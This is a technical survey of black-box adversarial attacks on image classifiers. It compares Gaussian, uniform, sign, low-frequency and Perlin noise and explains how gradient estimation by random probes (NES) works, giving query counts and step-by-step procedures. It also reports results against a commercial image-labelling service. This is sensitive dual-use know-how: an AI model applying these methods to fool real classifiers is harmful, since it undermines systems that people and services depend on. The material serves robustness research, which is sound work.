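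Clipping shortens strong noise proportionally more than weak noise. In experiments with noise about as strong as an adversarial perturbation, *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) found that clipping had little effect on the noise statistics. On an image with 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, Gaussian noise at s = 0.5 has a length of 194 before clipping. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) give an average length of 135 after clipping on ImageNet, which is about 30% less.

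A fair comparison by l2 norm has to equalise the lengths of the perturbations after clipping. An attacker can multiply a perturbation by a factor η before clipping, but a larger η also pushes more values out of range. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling* (Rauber and Bethge, 2020) shows how to calculate the right η directly. A pixel with change δ contributes η²δ² to the squared length until its value reaches 0 or 1, after which its contribution stays constant. The squared length is therefore piecewise linear in η². The algorithm sorts the pixels by the η at which they reach 0 or 1, finds the segment that contains the desired squared length and solves for η. Earlier software approximated η by binary search.

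In the earlier example, clipping reduced the third change of the perturbation (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03) to +0.02 and the perturbation's length from 0.052 to 0.047. To restore the original length, an attacker must scale the other two changes by a factor η that satisfies 2 × 0.0009 × η² + 0.0004 = 0.0027. This gives η = 1.13, so the two changes grow to +0.034 and −0.034. They then exceed a maximum change of 0.03, so an attacker under a limit on single changes cannot make up for the length lost to clipping.

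### A theory that covers a family of distributions

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, worked out how strong many kinds of noise have to be to change a classifier's decision. They measure the size of a perturbation δ by its lq norm, (|δ₁|^q + … + |δₙ|^q)^(1/q), where q is at least 1 (the p of their title). This is the Euclidean length when q = 2, and it approaches the largest single change as q goes to infinity. They draw the noise uniformly from all perturbations whose lq norm is at most a chosen size.

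At q = ∞, this is the uniform noise defined above, of size a. At q = 2, the perturbations fill a ball. Nearly all the volume of a ball in thousands of dimensions lies just under its surface, so the noise is practically a uniformly random point on a sphere. At q = 1, most changes are very small and a few are large, and the paper uses this to model sparse noise such as salt-and-pepper.

The theory gives the size at which a share τ of the draws changes the label, and compares it with the smallest deliberate change that does so, measured in the same norm. Theorem 1 concerns a linear two-class classifier with a list of weights w. Up to factors that depend only on τ, and provided τ is small enough, it states that

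noise size / smallest change = n^(1/q) × ‖w‖_q′ / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖_q′ is the norm of the weights with the exponent q′ that satisfies 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. For q = ∞ this is q′ = 1, the sum of the absolute weights.

The formula is simpler when written with the boundary distance r instead of the smallest change in the lq norm. If the classifier's score for the image is f, the smallest change has size |f|/‖w‖_q′, while r = |f|/‖w‖₂. Multiplying both sides of the formula by the smallest change cancels ‖w‖_q′, so the noise size is a factor times n^(1/q) × r. For uniform noise, n^(1/q) is 1, so a must be a fixed multiple of r. For the ball, the radius R must be a fixed multiple of r√n, so s = R/√n must be a fixed multiple of r. Both cases give the earlier rule that s must grow in proportion to r, whatever the number of pixels.

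Theorem 2 covers Gaussian noise, including noise with correlated pixels. When the pixel changes are independent and have equal s, and τ is below one third, it places the necessary s between

r / √(2 ln(1/τ)) and r / √(1 − √(3τ)).

For τ = 1.5%, these bounds are 0.35r and 1.13r. The half-space model gives the exact answer, 0.46r. The bounds are correct but too wide for an attacker to plan with, because noise at 0.35r succeeds about once in 530 draws and noise at 1.13r succeeds about once in five.

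Proposition 1 evaluates the ratio in Theorem 1 for a classifier whose weights point in a random direction. The proof expresses this direction as a Gaussian vector divided by its length, as for the sphere, and averages over the many weights. For every q above 1, the ratio grows in proportion to √n. It is √n at q = 2 and 0.80√n at q = ∞. For q = 1, it grows slightly faster, as √(2n ln n).

When q = ∞, the best deliberate perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.2 changes every value by only 0.0045, just over one of the 255 brightness steps. Uniform noise needs a = 0.17 to succeed once in 44 draws, which is 38 times as much. A classifier that uses a single pixel is again the exception, because its weights are (1, 0, …, 0) and the ratio is 1 instead of 0.80√n. As the paper points out, the problem then has only one dimension, and random noise needs about the same maximum change as a deliberate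 perturbation. The gap closes because the deliberate perturbation now needs a change of 0.2 instead of 0.0045.

The extra logarithm at q = 1 comes from the largest of n Gaussian values, which for large n approaches s√(2 ln n). This grows very slowly. At s = 0.1, the most likely largest change in Gaussian noise rises from 0.36 for 3,072 values to only 0.46 for the 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input. (The limiting formula itself gives somewhat higher figures, 0.40 and 0.50, because it is exact only for endless n.)

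#### From linear classifiers to neural networks

To extend the theorems to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues assume that the boundary is "locally approximately flat", meaning that near the image the boundary lies between two parallel planes at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r. Points in front of the nearer plane keep the original label, and points behind the farther plane get another one. The boundary may be jagged between the planes, so the assumption suits networks whose boundaries have kinks. The results then hold with bounds widened by the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

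Even when γ is small, the expected number of queries can vary widely. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, the planes lie at 0.18 and 0.22. The expected number of queries is then between 28 and 72 at s = 0.1, and between 6,300 and 185,000 at s = 0.05.

The planes also have to enclose the boundary as far out as the noise reaches, which is almost 28 times r at s = 0.1. This is a strong requirement, although it only has to hold for nearly all draws. In support, the paper shows nearly straight cross-sections of the boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, along random directions.

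Franceschi and colleagues then tested the theory on two classifiers. The first was linear and separated the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with 84% accuracy. For several values of q and 1,000 test images, they searched for the smallest noise size at which 1.5% of the draws changed the label. They compared the results with a formula that is based on Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 and has one free constant. With the constant set to 0.72, the formula fitted the results well for all q.

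The second classifier was VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet, tested on 200 validation images with the same threshold of 1.5% and the same constant of 0.72. They estimated the smallest deliberate change with DeepFool, a white-box attack. The formula again came close to the measured sizes at every q they tried. The constant came from a linear digit classifier, so the close match on a deep network is good evidence for the general scaling.

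The test is weaker evidence on the choice between two distributions. For an exactly flat boundary with random weights, the formula with 0.72 gives a = 0.51r for uniform noise, but under the half-space model a must be 0.80r for 1.5% of draws to succeed. At 0.51r, one draw in 3,000 would succeed instead of one in 67. Moderate errors in size are acceptable in a theory of how robustness scales. For an attacker, however, a factor of √3 in s is the difference between 44 queries and 3,800, and neither the theorems nor this test can resolve a factor of that size.

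Two further experiments with VGG-19 varied the noise. The first rounded pixel values to fewer brightness levels, which acts roughly like adding uniform noise. Most of the 8,000 images kept their label with as few as three bits, but this tested only one perturbation per image, and a blind attacker can try thousands. The second concentrated Gaussian noise on nearly white pixels while keeping its total strength constant. Across 30,000 images, the noise length at which 15% of draws changed the label mostly stayed between ½√n and 2√n times r, but it was above that range for some images with many white pixels. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the classifier's weights there do not resemble random ones.

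### Measured comparisons

Rusak and colleagues made the clearest direct comparison of Gaussian and uniform noise. They drew one random perturbation for each ImageNet test image and scaled it up until a ResNet-50 classifier misclassified the image. The table gives the median l2 norm of the perturbation at that point for three versions of the classifier. The last column is for noise from a small neural network trained to make the noise as harmful as possible, averaged over four training runs.

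| Training of the classifier | Gaussian | Uniform | Learned noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.0 | 39.1 | 15.7 |
| With Gaussian noise at s = 0.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 | 31.8 |
| With learned noise | 136.7 | 137.0 | 95.4 |

By the central limit argument, Gaussian and uniform noise should perform equally when their l2 norms are equal after clipping, and in this comparison their results differ by less than 0.3%. The results are also nearly equal for classifiers trained on noise, even those trained only on Gaussian noise. For the ordinary classifier, an l2 norm of 39 corresponds to s of about 0.1.

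These figures are perturbation sizes, not query counts, because each image was tested in only one direction. Under the half-space model, a difference of 0.3% in s would change the expected number of queries by about 1% at r/s = 2 and 5% at r/s = 4. But the medians are for noise strong enough to fool the classifier on half of the images, so they don't show what happens with weak noise that succeeds once in 10,000 draws.

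The learned noise is a serious complication because it needs only 40% of the length of the other two to fool the ordinary classifier, although all three are independent from one pixel position to the next. This would be impossible if only s mattered. The generating network takes all three colour values of a pixel as input, so it can link their changes, and nothing forces the changes to average zero. It may also produce a few large changes to which the classifier does not respond linearly. Rusak and colleagues don't separate these explanations. A black-box attacker couldn't copy the method directly, because training the generator requires the classifier's gradients. Still, the result limits the claim of equivalence to noise that has mean zero and independent colours, on a boundary that is close to flat.

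Adversarial training offers indirect evidence that Gaussian and uniform noise have similar effects. *Make Some Noise* (2022) adds random noise to training images before a single gradient step. Replacing uniform noise with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation gave very similar accuracy on clean images and under a strong white-box attack with ε = 8/255. The experiment tested how noise affects training, not how often noise alone fools a classifier.

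Other comparisons vary too much besides the type of noise to be informative. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) used both kinds of noise as baselines for attacks that carry over from one model to another. It built up the uniform noise in repeated steps, with each element between −1 and 1. For Gaussian noise, it drew a single perturbation with a standard deviation of 10 and, if that failed, tried up to ten more times. A difference between the two results could come from the distribution, but also from the size of the noise, the number of attempts or the procedure.

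Few recent studies directly compare Gaussian and uniform noise as attacks. Random noise is now used mostly as a control. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), for example, noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations had minimal effect on the models' predictions. The choice of distribution gets more attention in work on defences that add noise to every input to guarantee that the label won't change within some distance of that input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) compares several distributions and finds larger guarantees when the noise level may differ between pixels. This goal differs from an attacker's, because a defender wants noise that the classifier tolerates.

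Anyone with a classifier can run the missing comparison with existing software. *Foolbox* (2017), the paper that introduced the Python library of that name, included Gaussian and uniform noise attacks that search for the smallest successful size. The library's current documentation lists versions that draw repeatedly at a fixed l2 norm, 100 times by default, with or without the correction for clipping. For a fixed maximum change, it lists only uniform noise. Scaling a uniform draw so that its largest change equals ε hardly alters it, whereas the same scaling would reduce s for Gaussian noise on a CIFAR-10 image to less than a third of ε. The listed noise attacks do not include sign noise, the strongest of the four under a fixed maximum change.

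## Noise whose pixels are correlated

An attacker can also draw perturbations in which neighbouring pixels tend to change together. This can save far more queries than switching between Gaussian, uniform and sign noise of the same l2 norm.

Suppose a classifier depends equally on two neighbouring pixel values, and the image lies at distance r = 0.2 from the decision boundary. The change to each pixel is Gaussian with standard deviation s = 0.1. If the two changes are independent, the attack takes 44 queries on average. If their correlation is +0.9, it takes 14, because the changes mostly rise and fall together. If their correlation is −0.9, it takes about 8 billion, because the changes nearly cancel. In all three cases, each pixel's change has the same distribution, and the perturbation has the same average squared length.

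### The spread towards the boundary

The covariance of two pixel changes that average zero is the average of their product. The covariance matrix Σ lists this number for every pair of pixel values, with the variances on its diagonal. Let w be the list of weights that gives the direction towards the boundary. The movement in that direction is still the weighted sum of the pixel changes, but its variance is now wᵀΣw: multiply each covariance by the weights of its two pixels and add up the results. Under the half-space model, Gaussian noise therefore succeeds with probability

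p = Φ(−r/√(wᵀΣw)).

For independent noise, Σ has s² on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the square root is s. In the two-pixel example with correlation +0.9, the variance is 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.009 = 0.019, which gives a spread of 0.138, compared with 0.1 for independent noise.

The expression wᵀΣw also appears in the theorem on Gaussian noise by Franceschi and colleagues. They fix the average squared length of the noise and find that for most directions w, correlated noise has to be about as long as independent noise. If w is equally likely to point in any direction, the average of wᵀΣw doesn't depend on the correlations. Correlation helps only an attacker who can guess roughly which way w points.

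### An example with two frequency bands

The usual guess is that classifiers of photographs respond more to smooth patterns than to fine grain. A pattern's frequency is how rapidly it alternates between light and dark across the image. Broad patches have low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest.

The 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 image can be split into 192 low-frequency and 2,880 high-frequency ones. Independent noise at s = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, with its squared length divided evenly among all of them. If the attacker puts the same squared length into the low band alone, it is divided among a sixteenth as many directions, so the standard deviation in each rises from 0.05 to 0.2. The spread towards the boundary is then 0.2 times the square root of the low band's share of the squared weights in w. The table gives the expected number of queries at r = 0.2.

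| Low band's share of the squared weights | Independent noise | Low-frequency noise | High-frequency noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31,600 | over 10²³ | 20,200 |
| 6.25% (one sixteenth) | 31,600 | 31,600 | 31,600 |
| 25% | 31,600 | 44 | 258,000 |
| 50% | 31,600 | 13 | 46 million |

Even when only 25% of the weight lies in the low band, low-frequency noise is still far better, because its effectiveness depends on the weight per direction and the low band has few directions. The first row shows how much worse the noise performs when the attacker guesses the wrong band.

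### Drawing low-frequency noise

The discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses, rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of four pixels, the waves are

- (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50)
- (0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65)
- (0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50)
- (0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27)

in order of rising frequency. An attacker who wants smooth noise draws random amounts of the first two waves and none of the others. With amounts of 0.04 and 0.02, the pixel changes are about 0.033, 0.025, 0.015 and 0.007, so neighbours move together. In two dimensions, each wave is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one. The transform preserves l2 length, so Gaussian amounts of all the waves, with equal variance, would give ordinary independent noise.

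In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted noise to the lowest fraction k of the horizontal and vertical frequencies, treating the three colours separately. For a 224 by 224 image, k = 1/8 leaves 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of the 150,528 dimensions. They tested blind sampling on a ResNet-50 classifier with 1,000 ImageNet images, drawing perturbations of fixed length uniformly within the chosen band. Noise with k near 1/8 succeeded most often, and unrestricted noise least often.

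A white-box test in the same paper helps explain the result. A strong optimisation attack confined to k = 1/8 still succeeded on every image, but the mean squared change was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction, so the perturbations were about 1.6 times as long. If the attack were confined to the same number of randomly chosen directions, the half-space model predicts that the perturbations would be eight times as long. The factor of 1.6 implies that the band holds roughly 40% of the squared weight in less than 2% of the directions. At equal length, noise in this band would therefore have about five times the spread of independent noise towards the boundary. This estimate is rough because it rests on averages over many images.

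A band that is too narrow excludes useful directions. The white-box attack succeeded on 95.5% of images at k = 1/16 but only 56% at k = 1/32.

### Perlin noise

Perlin noise comes from computer graphics, where it supplies natural-looking textures for films. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) describes how to generate it. The program lays a square grid over the image and assigns each grid point a unit vector in a pseudo-random direction. For each pixel, it finds the four corners of the surrounding grid cell and takes the dot product of each corner's vector with the offset from that corner to the pixel. It then blends the four results with the weight function 6t⁵ − 15t⁴ + 10t³, where t runs from 0 to 1 across the cell. At the centre of a cell, the function equals one half, so the pixel gets the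 plain average of the four results.

Perlin noise divides the image into a grid and assigns an arrow to each grid corner. Pixels in the same cell depend on the same four arrows, so their values vary smoothly, and a coarser grid gives broader patches. Shuffling the table that assigns the arrows produces a new pattern. Perlin noise is not Gaussian, so its covariance matrix Σ doesn't determine its success rate exactly.

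*Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) compared Perlin noise with normal noise in a competition between attacks and defended classifiers. The attack had 1,000 queries for each of 200 colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and any wrong label counted as a success. It drew perturbations of a fixed l2 norm and used binary search to shrink that norm whenever one succeeded, so the classifier's answers affected only the size of the noise, not its direction. Against the five best defences, the median l2 norm was 11.15 for normal noise and 4.28 for Perlin noise. The paper reports this as a 63% reduction, though the rounded medians give 62%. The Perlin version was good enough for a top-ten place among the untargeted attacks.

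Suppose that normal noise of length 11.15 fools a classifier once in 1,000 queries. Under the half-space model, noise of length 4.28 would succeed about once in two quadrillion queries. Real boundaries aren't flat enough for that number to be reliable, but more queries could hardly make up for using the wrong kind of noise.

Co and colleagues instead limited the maximum change to ε = 16/255. They tested 5,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 perturbations of sign noise, which is usually the strongest independent noise under such a limit, and 1,000 Perlin patterns with random settings. The table gives the share of images that the classifier got wrong under at least one perturbation, excluding images it already got wrong unperturbed.

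| Classifier | Sign noise, 10,000 draws | Perlin noise, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 32% | 92% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 23% | 84% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 22% | 74% |

Perlin noise did much better with a tenth as many draws and no larger a perturbation. Gabor noise, which adds up many small wave patterns at random positions, came close, with 86% on Inception v3.

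Smoothness alone doesn't explain this result. Co and colleagues passed the Perlin values through a sine function, which turns gentle slopes into bands with many edges. Patterns with thinner bands tended to cause more errors on the ordinary classifiers, but the adversarially trained classifier was more vulnerable to broad patterns.

### Three biases for a boundary walk

Brunner and colleagues also modified the Boundary Attack, the best-known boundary walk, which normally draws its sideways steps from independent Gaussian noise. They added three biases:

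- **Frequency.** The attack draws the steps from Perlin noise.
- **Region.** The attack multiplies the noise at each pixel by the current difference between the adversarial image and the original, then rescales the step to its intended length. Where the two images already agree, a change would only have to be undone later.
- **Surrogate gradient.** The attacker computes a gradient on another, freely available classifier and mixes its sideways component into the random step.

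The region bias changes the variances on the diagonal of Σ, and the frequency bias changes the covariances off the diagonal. The surrogate gradient instead shifts the average step, so a poor surrogate may slow the attack without stopping it.

The tests used targeted, label-only attacks against Inception v3 on ImageNet, with an l2 limit of 25.89 and 15,000 queries. The 2018 paper used 1,000 images, and Brunner (2022) repeated the comparison on 200 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

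| Biases | Success, 2018 | Success, 2022 | Median queries, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 35% | about 25,400 (extrapolated) |
| Frequency | 57% | 70% | 7,649 |
| Region | 44% | 54% | 13,914 |
| Surrogate gradient | 38% | 49% | about 15,800 (extrapolated) |
| Frequency and region | 80% | 86% | 4,751 |
| All three | 85% | 94% | 3,906 |

Frequency gave the largest gain of the three in both tests, but the surrogate was weak. An attack that relied on surrogate gradients alone reached only 9% in the 2018 comparison. In the competition, with stronger surrogates and 1,000 queries, Perlin noise cut the median l2 norm of the targeted attack from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding surrogate gradients cut it further, to 9.5.

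The noise frequency has to suit the classifier. With only the frequency bias active, Brunner's attack succeeded on 70% of images at a Perlin frequency of 32 (a higher number means a finer pattern), 44% at 16, 25% at 8 and 4% at 1. Independent noise reached 35%, so very smooth noise was much worse than no bias. An attacker who doesn't know the best frequency can pick one at random for every step, and this still succeeded on 62% of images. Favouring frequencies around 32 raised the success rate to 74%, but Brunner chose that distribution after seeing which frequencies worked on the same images.

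### Low frequencies in other attacks

Guo and colleagues restricted two existing attacks to low-frequency DCT noise. For the untargeted Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. Part of this reduction came from also using a fixed sideways step, which needs one query per iteration instead of two. The modified attack chose k for each image by running several values side by side and dropping the least successful.

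Their comparison on NES, a gradient-estimation attack, is cleaner. They changed the distribution of its random probes, using k = 1/2, and the median number of queries for targeted attacks fell from 22,389 to 12,444. The success rate within 100,000 queries rose from 94.7% to 98.6%.

These results don't show whether low frequencies themselves help or whether any smaller search space would do. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, tested this with NES on ResNet-50, allowing 2,000 queries and an l2 norm of 5. NES succeeded on 52.0% of images without projection, 50.7% when they projected the search onto random directions, and 79.2% when they projected it onto low frequencies. So the choice of directions matters, as the formula predicts, because random directions are no more likely than others to contain the weight of w.

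For ResNet-50, their own attack searches only the 1,500 lowest-frequency waves. In each step, it raises the amount of each wave by 0.01, lowers it by 0.01 or leaves it alone, and it keeps the combined change only if the margin shrinks. For every wave, it counts the successful and failed steps that used each option, and it is more likely to choose options with higher success rates. All counts start at 1, so each option begins with a success rate of one half and a probability of one third. After one successful step that raised a wave, the success rate of raising it is two thirds, and the probability of raising it again is 40%, against 30% for each alternative.

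This attack succeeded on 84.8% of images, with an average of 668 queries when failures count as the full 2,000. A version that did not learn from earlier steps reached 82.9% with 790 queries. Ordinary NES averaged 1,521, so most of the attack's advantage over it did not depend on that learning, although the two methods differ in more than their frequencies. On Google's image-labelling service, the attack removed the top three labels from 84% of 50 images at ε = 16/255. Successful attacks took 314 queries on average, which would cost about 47 cents.

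### Dependence on data, training and architecture

A serious objection to low-frequency noise is that its advantage depends on the classifier. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, used a white-box attack to measure the distance to the decision boundary within separate DCT bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were much more even, so low-frequency noise should help less there.

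To find the cause, they swapped the low and high frequencies in the training images and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of distances to the decision boundary largely flipped too. This suggests that the frequencies at which a network is vulnerable depend strongly on its training data, not only on its design. Adversarial training moved the boundary away at all frequencies, but most at high ones. This should make low frequencies a relatively better choice for attacking robust classifiers, which fits the success of Perlin noise against the defended models in the competition.

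The harm from low-frequency perturbations still seems to depend on the classifier's architecture. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, compared convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local filters, with vision transformers, which divide it into patches and relate them to one another. They made white-box adversarial examples from small images, removed the high frequencies and restored them step by step. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency part of an adversarial example did almost no harm to ordinary convolutional networks but lowered the transformers' accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adversarially trained convolutional networks also showed an accuracy gap at low frequencies.

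Low-frequency noise may still be useful against ordinary convolutional networks. A white-box attack can put most of its perturbation into the high band because that band has many more directions. Even then, blind low-frequency noise can need far fewer queries, as the 25% row of the two-band table shows.

Later evidence is mixed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) analysed white-box perturbations on ImageNet and found that an ordinary vision transformer relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes vision transformers as especially sensitive to small shifts in the position of low-frequency waves. It also warns that early claims about their robustness often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

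The clearest counterexample to the usual advantage of low-frequency noise comes from models that answer questions about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), white-box attacks at ε = 8/255 succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples with low frequencies and 82.3% with high ones. Random noise made the answers about equally unstable whether it was in the low band, in the high band or across all frequencies.

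These studies don't report how many random draws an attack would need, so they don't show how many queries it would save on current transformers. Recent attacks still use the low-frequency assumption. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack, draws Gaussian noise from the lowest quarter of the DCT frequencies along each image axis, which leaves 9,408 of 150,528 dimensions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) replaces the fixed band with a distribution based on the frequencies in the image itself. This gives a label-only attack its first direction without using a query, and the boundary is closer in that direction than with blind random sampling.

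## Estimating the gradient from random probes

A score-based attacker can use the scores that blind sampling ignores to work out which direction lowers the margin, and then move the image that way. The attacker finds this direction by sending probes, small random changes to the image used only to measure how the score changes.

### From two scores to a direction

Let f(x) be the margin of image x. The attacker draws a list u of n random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, chooses a probe size h and queries the two images x + hu and x − hu. The slope of the margin along u is approximately

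D = [f(x + hu) − f(x − hu)] / (2h).

This is the two-sided difference. The attacker multiplies every entry of u by D, does the same for m probes and averages the results:

ĝ = (D₁u₁ + … + Dₘuₘ) / m.

On average, the product of D and u equals the gradient g, apart from a small error due to curvature. For the first pixel value, the product Du₁ contains g₁u₁², which averages to g₁, and cross terms such as g₂u₁u₂, which average to zero.

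Suppose an image has two pixel values, a margin of 0.5 and a gradient of (0.6, −0.2), and h = 0.001. The probe (+1, +1) gives margins of 0.5004 and 0.4996, so D = 0.4 and the estimate is (0.4, 0.4), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The probe (+1, −1) gives D = 0.8 and an estimate of (0.8, −0.8). The average of the two estimates is (0.6, −0.2), which equals the gradient because there are as many probes as pixel values and the probes are at right angles. A real image has far more pixel values than the number of probes an attacker can make.

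The attacker then takes a step that should lower the margin. If each pixel value may change by at most ε, the usual step lowers the value by a fixed amount where the gradient estimate is positive and raises it by the same amount where the estimate is negative. The attacker clips the total change to ±ε and the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Under an l2 limit, the attacker moves the image a fixed distance in the direction opposite the estimate and scales down the total perturbation if its length exceeds the limit.

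### Choosing the probe size

The probes don't need to fool the classifier, so their size is separate from that of the final perturbation. The best-known attack of this kind, from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), used Gaussian probes with h = 0.001 and a maximum change of ε = 0.05. At the input size of Inception-v3, such a probe has an l2 norm of about 0.52, while that of the final perturbation may reach 25.9.

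If h is too small, rounding can erase the probe. If the attacker has to upload an ordinary image file, with brightness steps of 1/255, about 95% of the pixel changes in a Gaussian probe with h = 0.001 round to zero. Rounding in the scores can also hide the probe's effect. Suppose a margin of 0.5 falls steadily to zero over a boundary distance of r = 0.2. The two margins in a pair then typically differ by about 0.005, which is easy to detect if scores have eight decimal places but is often lost if they have two.

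Random noise in the scores causes a similar error. The formula divides by 2h, so making the probe ten times smaller makes the error in the slope ten times larger. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) therefore treats the probe size as a setting to tune.

Some defences probably make the gradient harder to estimate. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, found that a gradient-estimation attack on Inception-v3 succeeded on 95.5% of images without a defence, 47.3% when the defence compressed each input as a JPEG and 23.2% when it altered each input at random. Compression can remove small probes, and random alterations make the scores noisy. Both defences can also weaken the final perturbation, so bad gradient estimates may explain only part of the drop.

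If h is too large, the margin is no longer close to linear between the two queries. Suppose the margin at distance t along a probe is 0.5 − 0.4t + 2t², so the true slope at the image is −0.4. With h = 0.1, the one-sided difference [f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h gives −0.2, half the true slope. The two-sided difference gives −0.4 because the 2t² term is the same on both sides and cancels. In general, the one-sided error shrinks in proportion to h and the two-sided error in proportion to h², provided the score is smooth enough.

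Farzin, Pun and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical-Design Oracles for Zeroth-Order Optimisation*, give upper bounds on the two-sided error for Gaussian probes and for probes drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius 1. At the same h, the Gaussian bound is n + 2 times as large, mostly because Gaussian probes are about √n times as long. If the attacker adjusts h to match the lengths, the bounds differ only by a factor of (n + 2)/n, so the choice of probe hardly affects the curvature error.

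A two-sided difference takes two queries per probe. A one-sided difference takes one, plus a single query for the unperturbed image that all the probes share. With 101 queries, an attacker can measure 100 one-sided slopes or 50 two-sided ones. When h is small and the scores are precise, the extra probes can improve the gradient estimate more than the greater accuracy of two-sided slopes would.

### Natural evolution strategies

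Natural evolution strategies (NES) is a general optimisation method that needs only function values. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) applied it to image classifiers. NES uses the average score over copies of the image with Gaussian noise added. Moving the image slightly shifts the distribution of these copies, so those on one side become more likely and those on the other side less likely. The gradient of the average score therefore equals the average of f(x + hu) × u / h, which the attacker can estimate from scores alone. If every draw u is paired with −u, this becomes the two-sided formula above.

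The 2018 version was a targeted attack, so it raised the probability of a chosen wrong class instead of lowering the margin. One step works as follows:

1. Draw 25 Gaussian probes and add their mirror images.
2. Query the image with each of the 50 probes added, and read the target class's probability.
3. Combine the answers into a gradient estimate.
4. Move every pixel value by 0.01 in the direction of the estimate's sign.
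5. Clip the total change to ±0.05, then start again from the new image.

On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack made Inception-v3 return the chosen class in 99.2% of cases, with a median of 11,550 queries. Measuring one full gradient pixel by pixel would take 536,406 queries, 46 times as many. The 2017 version had the same success rate and reported a mean of 24,780 queries. The mean is probably so much higher than the median because a few images took very many queries. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of images with a mean of 4,910 queries. Both versions allowed up to a million queries per image. Later attacks need far fewer queries.

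Ilyas and colleagues also adapted NES to classifiers that return only the top label and its score. The attack starts from a picture of the target class, so that the classifier returns the target's score, and alternates between moving closer to the original picture and raising that score. It succeeded on 93.6% of images, with a median of 49,624 queries. With ε = 0.1, a version of this attack made Google's image-labelling service label a picture of skiers as "dog", with a score of 91%.

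### How much of the gradient the probes capture

Suppose the attacker's m probes are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They can be extended to a full set of n such directions, and the squared slopes along all n directions add up to the squared length of the gradient. If the directions are random, each contributes an average of 1/n of that total, so the m probes together capture an average of m/n.

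The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient is the square root of the captured share. It is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With 100 probes, the cosine is about 0.18 for CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072) and 0.019 at the input size of Inception-v3 (n = 268,203), where the estimate is almost at right angles to the gradient.

Independent probes overlap slightly, so they capture a little less of the gradient than orthonormal ones. For m probes drawn uniformly from a sphere in n dimensions, a theorem by Cheng and colleagues gives a share of m/(n + m − 1) of the gradient's squared length. For 100 probes on an Inception-v3 input, this is practically the same as the m/n for orthonormal probes. The difference matters only when m is close to n. When m = n, orthonormal probes recover the whole gradient, while independent ones capture about half of its squared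 length.

### Why such a weak direction still helps

A cosine of 0.019 is small, but much larger than random noise typically achieves. Noise of length R typically moves the image only s = R/√n towards or away from the boundary. A step of the same length along a gradient estimated from m probes moves it about R√(m/n), or s√m, so 100 probes make this movement ten times as large. If the boundary is flat and the slopes are accurate, the step also always moves the image towards the boundary, because each probe contributes a squared slope, which can't be negative.

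The attacker therefore needs about (r/s)² probes to have a roughly even chance of crossing a flat boundary. The table compares this with blind sampling at the same perturbation length, counting two queries per probe.

| r/s | Blind sampling, expected queries | Gradient estimation, queries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 8 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 billion | 72 |
| 10 | over 10²³ | 200 |

Halving the allowed perturbation length quadruples the number of queries needed for gradient estimation, while the number needed for blind sampling soon becomes impractically large. If the limit is instead a maximum change ε, with s = ε, gradient estimation needs about 1.6 times as many probes when the gradient points in a random direction.

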